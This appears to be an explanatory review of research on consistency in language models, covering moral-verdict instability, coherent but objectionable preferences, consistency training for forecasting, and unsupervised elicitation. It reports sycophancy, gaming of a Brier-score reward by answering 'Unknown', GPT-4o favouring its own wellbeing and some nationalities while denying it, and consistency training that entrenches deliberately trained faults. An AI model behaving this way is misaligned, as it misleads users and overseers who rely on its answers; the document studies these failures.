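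*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing language models with people on questions like these. The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The second and third had 474 and 491 participants, and the third used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Most of the models, but not the human participants, were biased towards answering "no", so reversing the question could change the models' advice.

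The models also had a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning that they more often recommended doing nothing. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than answering "no" to both questions about the roommate, which nobody can defend. Many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view could favour inaction in every dilemma without contradiction.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) argues that human biases are often useful shortcuts, so anyone who wants to remove them from a model must first decide which ones are harmful. A check for contradictions can settle whether the bias towards "no" is harmful, but not whether the preference for inaction is.

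The fourth study looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one trained as a chatbot, one without that training, and one trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. A person who rates one reply to one wording can't tell that the opposite wording would have produced the opposite advice.

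Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about language models' moral views can't be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

### Instant answers and reasoning

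Newer models may give steadier verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered with its reasoning mode off, or at its lowest setting, and again with it on. Madur asked every question three times and used the majority verdict.

Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without reasoning. Across all the models, 48 of 50 comparisons matched without reasoning and 46 of 50 with it. Madur had hypothesized that paraphrases would change a fair number of verdicts, and rejected that hypothesis.

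Ten pairs are too few to show that the problem has gone away, since the margin of error for each model is about 20 percentage points either way. The task was also easier than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. The verdicts were binary, so a model couldn't switch from blaming one person to blaming both. Many of the 100 scenarios were famous, such as the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The models' training data probably included many discussions of these cases, so the models may have been repeating the usual answer.

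Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts, but it changed the ethical theory the model named as its justification in 9% to 19% of scenarios. A model may therefore reach the same verdict twice for different stated reasons, and a test that compares only verdicts would count this as consistent.

On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur calls this increase only suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Reasoning also led the models to disagree on four scenarios where they had all agreed.

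Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Longer reasoning does not guarantee stable verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models and found that 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed. The models rechecked their conclusions most often on the dilemmas where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those dilemmas were hard.

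### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

A changed verdict counts as a failure only if the new description neither omits nor adds anything relevant. A good paraphrase meets this condition. So does moving the instructions or relabelling the options, because neither changes the dilemma.

Even a small edit may change facts that matter to the verdict. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples, the edit removed a sentence in which the narrator of a story about body image gave her height and weight, and most of the models changed their verdict. A reader could reasonably think those facts mattered. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one marked unintended changes in 19% of them and the other in 8%.

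A persuasive remark can be evidence. If most people who heard the story thought the narrator had overreacted, they may have noticed something the narrator left out. "This isn't the first time" adds a new fact about the narrator's behaviour. A model that ignored such remarks would give more stable verdicts, but not necessarily better ones.

A change in verdict is harder to judge when the narrator also changes. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out unflattering details, and a sensible listener allows for this. A neutral third-person account suggests that someone impartial has established the facts. The same events can then justify a different verdict, because the listener has better reason to believe they happened as described.

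On the whole, narrators came out worse in the rewritten versions. Of the verdicts that changed with the narration and moved the narrator into or out of blame, 1,852 moved towards blame and 1,254 away from it. If doubt about the narrator's side of the story explained the results, we might expect the opposite, because the rewritten versions give less reason for that doubt. Chatbots tend to side with the person they are talking to, and this may have protected the narrators who told their own stories. That would be an error, since asking the question doesn't make someone less at fault. But the figures include the versions that stayed in the first person, and the change of labels could also explain part of the difference.

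A tester could separate these explanations by adding to both versions that a witness had confirmed every detail. A model that was only being careful about one-sided testimony should then give the same verdict whoever tells the story.

### The particularist objection

Other checks change the case itself and assume that the change should not affect the verdict, or should shift it in only one direction. Madur gave models ten dilemmas in three versions each, changing details such as a person's race, age, occupation or criminal history. DeepSeek's verdict varied across versions in three of the ten dilemmas without reasoning, and in one with reasoning. A criminal record should sometimes affect such a verdict, though race almost never should.

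Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt that we can decide in advance which features of a case are relevant. On their view, the same feature can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Two cases that look alike may therefore deserve different verdicts, and a model that treats them differently may be detecting a morally relevant difference rather than being inconsistent.

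The objection applies to the bail test of Fluri and colleagues, who assumed that a more serious record can never favour release. A particularist could describe a suspect whose record of an earlier conviction shows that he attended every court hearing. The extra conviction would then be a reason to trust him.

The particularist objection doesn't apply to paraphrases. Particularists agree with nearly everyone else that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A dilemma and its paraphrase describe the same case, so both should get the same verdict.

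When cases differ in substance, a tester can ask the model which difference justified the change in verdict, then check whether that reason also affects its verdicts in other cases. If a model's stated reason for refusing bail is a suspect's unstable housing, it should usually give weight to housing in other bail cases too. Courts need this consistency, even if a strict particularist would say that it proves little because housing might matter in one case and not in the next. People need to know roughly how a judge will treat them, and nobody can appeal against a decision whose reasons apply only once.

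### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers use consistency to reach conclusions as well as to find mistakes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method for doing this, which he called reflective equilibrium. We begin with our considered judgments, the ones we make calmly and without a personal stake, and look for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever we find less convincing, and continue until the principles and judgments agree.

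Suppose someone believes that eating pigs is fine and eating dogs is wrong. They try to justify this with the principle that it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, and then learn that pigs are at least as intelligent as dogs. They can accept that eating pigs is wrong, give up the principle, or find another difference between the animals. Consistency requires some change in their views, but it doesn't determine which of these options they should choose.

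Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that this method only rearranges our prejudices. He argued that beliefs gain no credibility from fitting together unless some of them were credible to begin with. Agreement between witnesses likewise adds nothing if none of them is credible. Peter Singer had argued in 1974 that many of our moral judgments are probably left over from abandoned religious doctrines, distorted views about sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Making such judgments consistent would still leave us with prejudices.

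Defenders of the method reply that it should include more than judgments and principles. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed from Rawls's later work, people also consider rival moral theories and evidence from psychology and history about where their judgments came from. Someone who learns that a conviction began as a defence of slavery has a reason to drop it, however well it fits their other beliefs. Singer later accepted that a method wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs would escape his objection, but added that it would no longer be a distinctive method.

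T. M. Scanlon's defence is that there is no real alternative, because anyone who rejects a moral judgment as a prejudice must rely on some other judgment that seems more secure. Singer, for example, relies on the principle that everyone's interests count equally. This argument shows that we have to start from some judgment, but it leaves open whether some starting points are better than others.

The moral views a language model starts from come from its training. A person can ask how a conviction arose and discount it, but checking only whether a model's verdicts match doesn't test whether the model can do the same. A model that had thoroughly absorbed one prejudice would pass this check more easily than one that had absorbed two conflicting views from different writers.

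### Coherent preferences with objectionable contents

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found what Brandt's objection would lead us to expect. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 models many pairs of these states and asked which one the models would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. To remove the effect of position, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

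One test checked whether preferences went in circles, with a model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle on average. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could explain all of a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness. The probability of choosing x over y is then

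P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The researchers chose the values that best fitted some of the answers and then used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In the terms of Andrews's proposal, their choices looked more like those of an agent with a stable utility function.

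The contents of these preferences were another matter. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers asked about various numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

value of N lives = a × log N + b

From these curves, Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

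Critics have focused on the forced choice. A model that values all lives equally can't express that when it has to answer "A" or "B", so its answer must show some slight leaning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that this matters, since models often gave no verdict without the fixed labels. Combining results from both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" reverses its choice whenever the options are swapped, but the combined result is 50% for each option, which looks like indifference.

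The calculation can also turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, so that a is only 0.1 for both countries, while b is 0.23 higher for Japan. If the combined variance is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time. But the curves would imply that ten American lives are worth one Japanese life, because 0.1 × log 10 is also 0.23. If a were 0.5, a model with the same ratio would choose the Japanese life 87% of the time, so the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the preference is.

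These objections weaken the claim that GPT-4o values lives at those rates more than they weaken the finding about coherence, because purely random answers would have produced more circular preferences.

It is also unclear how much these preferences guide what models do outside the test. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest calculated value a little over 60% of the time. This is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the calculated values still failed to predict many choices.

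GPT-4o's preferences also look less coherent if we count its stated principles. A model that says all lives matter equally but repeatedly favours some countries in its choices has the kind of conflict that Rawls wanted people to notice. Mazeika and colleagues compared choices only with other choices, so this conflict didn't lower the model's score. A tester could look for such conflicts by asking for the general principle in one conversation and the particular choices in others. Changing either the principle or the choices to fit the other would make the model equally consistent. Most people would want it to keep the principle and change the choices, but that preference comes from their own moral views.

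## What happens when models are made more consistent

In several comparisons, language models that contradicted themselves less also forecast better. If coherence itself made forecasts accurate, removing contradictions should improve them. A developer can always remove a contradiction between two answers by changing one to fit the other. Researchers have tested this prediction by adjusting models' answers afterwards to make them consistent and by training models to contradict themselves less.

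### Correcting one forecast at a time

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a language model's forecasts. Given a question, it generates logically related ones, such as the question's negation, and prompts the model for a separate forecast on each. If the forecasts are inconsistent, it calculates the consistent set that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's forecasts. It then reports the number in that set for the original question.

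Suppose the model gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing. The second forecast implies a 60% chance of passing, and ArbitrageForecaster would report about 71%.

The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program compares 50% with 60% for the first wording and reports about 55%. It compares 60% with 70% for the second and reports about 65%. Repeating the correction can help, but for checks on two questions, each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16.

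The researchers tested the program on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with up to four rounds of correction. They targeted the negation check, the paraphrase check and the expected-evidence check, which compares a forecast for one event with forecasts that depend on a second event. The program made the model more consistent on whichever check it targeted, and additional rounds increased the gain. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. Targeting negation and paraphrase together improved both.

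Correcting forecasts for one check didn't reliably improve consistency on the others or make the forecasts more accurate. Because of cost, the researchers tested only a few versions of the program, so they may have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

### Where the guaranteed improvement goes

This result does not contradict the dominance theorem. Under the theorem, moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total score whatever happens, but the score of a single forecast can still get worse, and ArbitrageForecaster reports only one forecast from the set.

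With squared errors, the nearest coherent forecasts to 80% and 40% are 70% and 30%. If the bill passes, the penalties change as follows.

| Forecast | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes (reported) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| The bill doesn't pass (discarded) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the bill passes, the total score improves by 0.02, as the theorem guarantees, but the score of the forecast the user sees gets worse. If the bill fails, the total again improves by 0.02, and the score of the forecast the user sees improves too, from 0.64 to 0.49.

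A short formula shows when the correction helps on average. Let p be the direct forecast, p′ the forecast implied by the negated question, m the midpoint between them, and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Then

(m − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(p′ − y)² − ¼(p − p′)²

The midpoint of p and p′ beats the direct forecast p only if the penalty for p′ is lower than the penalty for p, or higher by less than half of (p − p′)². If a model is noticeably worse at negated questions, averaging the two answers gives a worse forecast than using the direct one alone.

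The guaranteed gain is also often tiny. When forecasts for an event and its negation contradict each other by ten percentage points, removing the contradiction guarantees a reduction of only 0.005 in their total penalty. By comparison, someone who always says 50% has a total penalty of 0.5.

### Training on outcomes alone

The reverse experiment is to train a model for accuracy and see whether it becomes more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles, such as who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gave an answer and stated its confidence, and training rewarded it for being right and for stating a confidence that matched its chance of being right. The reward was based on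 what had actually happened and did not include a measure of consistency.

The trained model, OpenForecaster, was more accurate and better calibrated than the original, and it was competitive with much larger models. The researchers tested both versions on Paleka and colleagues' consistency benchmark, whose questions resolve by the end of 2028. The table shows the average arbitrage profit on some of the benchmark's checks.

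| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten together | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but averaging the scores for its ten checks gives 15%. On the statistical measure of inconsistency that Paleka and colleagues also used, the improvement was only 4%.

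Better forecasting therefore came with more coherence on some checks, but not on the negation check, which is the simplest. One possible reason is that the model had little practice with questions that have a negation, since most of the training questions asked for a name or a place and only about 2,000 could be answered yes or no. The model may also have moved its forecasts further from 50%, which makes the negation check harder to pass. Chandak and colleagues did not test either explanation.

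### Reconciling forecasts by their reasons

Correcting a contradiction requires knowing which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

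The two numbers can't settle this, but the reasons behind them might. One forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on the state of the economy, and a reader of both arguments could judge which is stronger. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each original one, including its negation, rival outcomes, and broader or narrower versions of the event.
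2. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, gave a forecast and its reasoning for each question separately.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, read all the forecasts and reasoning for the group and produced a revised forecast for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model with three penalties of about equal weight: its squared error on questions with known outcomes, the size of its contradictions, and the distance between its forecasts and GPT-5.1's original ones. As with OpenForecaster, real outcomes provided the outside signal.

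The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's original Brier score was 0.152. The table shows how each method changed that score and two kinds of contradiction. In a "totals" contradiction, probabilities that should add up to 100% don't. In an "order" contradiction, a broader event is rated less likely than a narrower one it includes.

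| Method | Brier score | Totals | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

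The full method improved both accuracy and consistency, but the consistency penalty didn't cause the gain in accuracy. Without the penalty (second row), the forecasts were just as accurate but contained far more contradictions. The model's access to GPT-5.1's reasoning mattered much more for accuracy. In another version, the smaller model read ten separate forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related questions. Its Brier score improved by 8.9%, which was not significantly different from the full method's improvement. So comparing related questions may have added little accuracy beyond what the model gained by learning from real outcomes how to weigh several arguments.

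Making forecasts more consistent does not always make them more accurate. GPT-5.1's forecasts became less accurate after it removed every contradiction from them (last row of the table).

Simply adjusting forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8% in Yuan and colleagues' main test, although they warn that it can reduce accuracy. Their data also suggest why ArbitrageForecaster achieved so little with negation. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.1517 on direct questions and a worse score, 0.176, on negated ones. The average squared gap between a direct forecast and the one implied by its negation was 0.047. By the midpoint formula, averaging each pair would have given a score of 0.1524, slightly worse than using the direct forecasts alone. In the larger groups of questions, about seven on average, the correction could draw on more forecasts.

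### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy used the Dutch book to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. An imaginary bettor looked for the most profitable bet against the model, and training penalised the model for the bettor's profit. The bets exploited inconsistencies between the model's answers to a claim and its negation, or between its answers to the same claim in Russian and in English.

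In the first version, the model also trained on ordinary factual questions with known answers. The median profit on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four training runs, the model's ability to follow simple chains of comparisons fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two ways training could go wrong. The model could give 50% to everything, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

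The second version also penalized squared error on the claims the bettor was betting on, wherever Dragonevskiy knew whether they were true, so training rewarded accuracy as well as coherence. The table compares the original model with averages over ten training runs of each version.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on facts only | Trained on facts, with the bettor and the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
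| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between the two languages | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Only one of the ten runs clearly went wrong this time, and another narrowly missed the stability target. The model became far more coherent without losing accuracy, but its accuracy didn't clearly improve either, since the difference between 83% and 85% is within the variation between runs.

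A further test separated the two parts of the method by applying the extra penalty without the bettor. This cut the median profit on negation to 0.118 but did not reduce contradictions between the languages. The bettor therefore produced most of the coherence, while the known facts kept that coherence from becoming empty.

Dragonevskiy also moved the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent probabilities. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of the same question in different forms. As with forecasts, removing the contradiction sometimes moved the better answer towards the worse one.

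### Coherent because certain

Larger models looked more coherent even before Dragonevskiy trained them. Within a single question format, the median arbitrage profit was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the larger model was also close to certain on most items, and such certainty can produce coherence without knowledge. A model that assigns a probability of 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation passes the negation check whether or not the claim is true.

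To measure this, Dragonevskiy calculated

informativeness = 1 − H(p) / H(0.5)

where H is the entropy of a probability, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. A forecast of 50% has an informativeness of 0, one of 90% has about 0.53, and one of 99% has about 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, although many of the claims concerned invented things about which nobody could know the truth.

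The model still contradicted itself on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths when the test included bets across formats. The median profit against it was between 0.43 and 0.48. The most a bettor can win from two contradictory answers is 0.5, so the model often gave contradictory answers with near certainty. On capital cities, where its answers were presumably reliable, the profit was about zero.

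Dragonevskiy calls this pattern "confident degeneration" and warns that it accounts for at least part of the apparent gain in coherence with size. These models are small by current standards. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much less confident about invented things than about real ones, so language model training does not inevitably cause the problem. Still, the pattern makes a low arbitrage profit hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how confident the answers were.

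### Steadier moral verdicts, but no better ones

Training on forecasts and factual questions can use an outside signal, because someone eventually learns the answer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried training a model on moral questions without such a signal, hoping that rewarding it for good arguments would improve its moral judgment.

Researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used logic software to confirm that the two duties in each one could not both be fulfilled. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments it preferred, without using any information about which verdicts were right.

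| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the order of the options affected the model less than half as often. The model also contradicts itself when it sides with whoever tells the story, because both parties to a quarrel get its support, but training changed this too little to matter. Accuracy on fables, the only one of these tests with an agreed answer, fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The researchers trained the model only once with this method, although two variants gave the same general pattern.

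The training mostly changed how the model wrote. Its arguments used many more words like "must" and "should", and the share of evasive replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has said. Someone who describes a partner as selfish would get firm advice about living with a selfish partner, whereas a better adviser might question the description.

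The model's steadiness did not carry over to its other task, judging arguments written by people. There, it changed its preference with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of cases before training and 38.5% afterwards.

Steady verdicts were also easy to get without any training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the original model four arbitrary examples of answered questions, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 4.3% of the time, but it still sided with narrators in 48.8% of cases. Four carefully chosen examples reduced that to 26.8%, though the model then accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

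### Goodhart's law

These results illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. For example, a test may show fairly well how much mathematics a class has learned. But if the school pays teachers based on the scores, some will teach only what is on the test, and the scores will rise faster than the students' knowledge.

Coherence predicted accuracy among forecasting models that nobody had trained specifically to be coherent. Knowing more about the world was probably one of the main reasons some of those models contradicted themselves less. A model trained on coherence could achieve it in easier ways, such as answering 50% to every question or being certain about everything. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy their checks without becoming a better forecaster.

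The moral experiment is a less direct case because its training target was the model's own preference among arguments, and steadier verdicts were a side effect. But a developer who judged the training by the first row of the table would have thought it a success.

Using real outcomes doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model using only a version of the Brier score, it answered about 40% of questions with "Unknown" and almost no confidence. This guaranteed a score of about zero, while a wrong guess made with any confidence would have scored lower. They reduced these answers to about 4% of questions by adding a separate reward for being right.

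Training for consistency can also strengthen a model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained language models to have particular faults, then applied seven methods that reward agreement among a model's own answers. They tested 108 such models. One fault was sycophancy, in this case agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. For example, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7, and ask whether that is right.

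The most successful consistency training methods reduced cheating on tasks in about 80% of runs and broad harmful behaviour in about 75%. But each method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and more often made it worse. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to remove faults that appear only under some conditions and reinforce stable ones.

Some methods draw several answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. This selection provably makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the method keeps the most confident of three. If flattering answers are always more confident than the others, their share rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they are always less confident, it falls to 0.4³, or 6%. In the experiments, however, selection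 explained only part of the changes. Training a model on its own answers without selecting among them had much of the beneficial effect on cheating and harmful behaviour.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers should train language models to be consistent. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect faults that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model may agree with a conservative user and also with a liberal user on the same question. Each reply may look reasonable alone, so the sycophancy is visible only to someone who reads both.

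They propose adding a score for relations between answers to the usual training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L(θ) measures how well a model with parameters θ does on ordinary examples. The function φ scores how consistent the answers y₁ to yₙ are, given the questions x₁ to xₙ, and E is the average of φ over the answers the model gives. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The same formula can cover paraphrases, logical consequences, or the match between a model's predictions about its own behaviour and what it does.

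The practical argument for training models to be consistent is that another language model can often detect whether two replies conflict, even if nobody can write the correct reply. Developers could therefore train on many questions without an answer key. Consistency is also valuable apart from accuracy. A bank that uses a model to assess loans would want two identical applicants to get the same decision, even if it can't be sure which decision is right.

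Pres and colleagues accept that a model could be consistent, and so satisfy φ, while giving useless answers, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They therefore either keep L(θ), which depends on correct examples or an external reward, or limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They leave open how much performance a model may lose on tasks where the best answer depends on context.

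The experiments fit this more modest proposal fairly well. The two that reduced contradictions without losing accuracy, by Yuan and colleagues and by Dragonevskiy, also trained models on correct answers. Limiting how much training can change a model seems to be a weaker safeguard, since accuracy on fables still fell when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used such a limit. None of these experiments showed that the consistency term itself made answers more accurate. Its clearest benefit was making answers more consistent, which may be reason enough to include it.

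### Checks the model has not practised

If a model can learn to pass particular checks, developers can test it on others. For example, they might train it on negation and paraphrase but test it on the conditional check. ArbitrageForecaster would have failed such a test, because its gains rarely carried over to checks it had not targeted. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, so that no single trick works for all of them. They also suggest training a second AI system to find questions that make the first contradict itself.

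Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of the second idea. A small network divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four exploited genuine logical relations, and the other four were decoys, such as a bet that treated a claim and the negation of an unrelated claim as opposites. Without being told which bets were genuine, the network learned to put 75% of its stake on them, up from about 50%. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the perfect bettor, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower (74% on average, compared with 91%) and varied more between runs.

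Testing a model on new wordings is another way to find out whether it has learned a rule or only a phrase. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5, on claims negated with the Russian for "it is not the case that", then tested it with the Russian for "it is false that". With the new wording, the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a version trained only on facts. With the wording used in training, the median profit was less than 0.00001. Most of the coherence carried over to the new wording, but some of it depended on the phrase used in training.

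Fresh checks can show whether a model's consistency is general, but not whether the model is right. Dragonevskiy points out that bets based only on logic can't exploit someone who believes coherently that the earth is flat. Only facts can expose that mistake, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the decline in their model's judgment by using fables, where they could compare its answers with the correct morals.

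## Tests in which coherence and truth come apart

The two training methods that reduced contradictions without losing accuracy also used known answers. *Unsupervised elicitation* aims to do without them. It searches for a coherent set of answers, on the assumption that this set will be the true one. This would be most useful where a model can answer questions that its examiners can't. It works surprisingly well on some tasks, but on others it finds coherent answers to a different question from the one the researchers asked.

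### Searching inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early method of this kind, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. They therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and ignored what it wrote.

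The method turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small program called a probe converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. The researchers adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements. The first term is the negation check. The second penalises hedging, since a probe could otherwise pass by giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.61 for 0.9 and 0.6.

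The two statements also end in different words, and a probe could easily detect that difference instead of truth. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sorts statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried treating each group as the true one and reported the more accurate result, which requires knowing some of the answers. They suggest that compound statements could, in principle, show which group is true. "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the true group should be the one with fewer compound statements.

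The researchers tested six language models, all now old, on ten sets of questions. They left one out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test data. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, versus 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the method missed.

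The method also stayed accurate when the researchers tried to mislead a model by first showing it questions with wrong answers. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. However, showing questions with correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens this evidence because the extra text may simply have confused the model.

Another result raised doubts about the role of consistency. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. It does not use the rule that probabilities must add up to one, but it was right 70.1% of the time, nearly as often as contrast-consistent search.

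### Arbitrary features pass the same test

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. The argument takes four steps:

1. Choose any property of a question, such as having an even number of letters.
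2. Consider a probe that gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and does the reverse if it doesn't.
3. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too.
4. No probe can have a loss below zero, so this one is optimal, although its answers depend only on the number of letters.

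They also proved a more general result for a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. One can take any probe and reverse its answers to any chosen questions without changing the loss.

Both results depend on the loss comparing each question only with its own negation. Reversing the answer about cats therefore does not conflict with the answer about dogs. Adding checks between questions would rule out many arbitrary features, including the number of letters.

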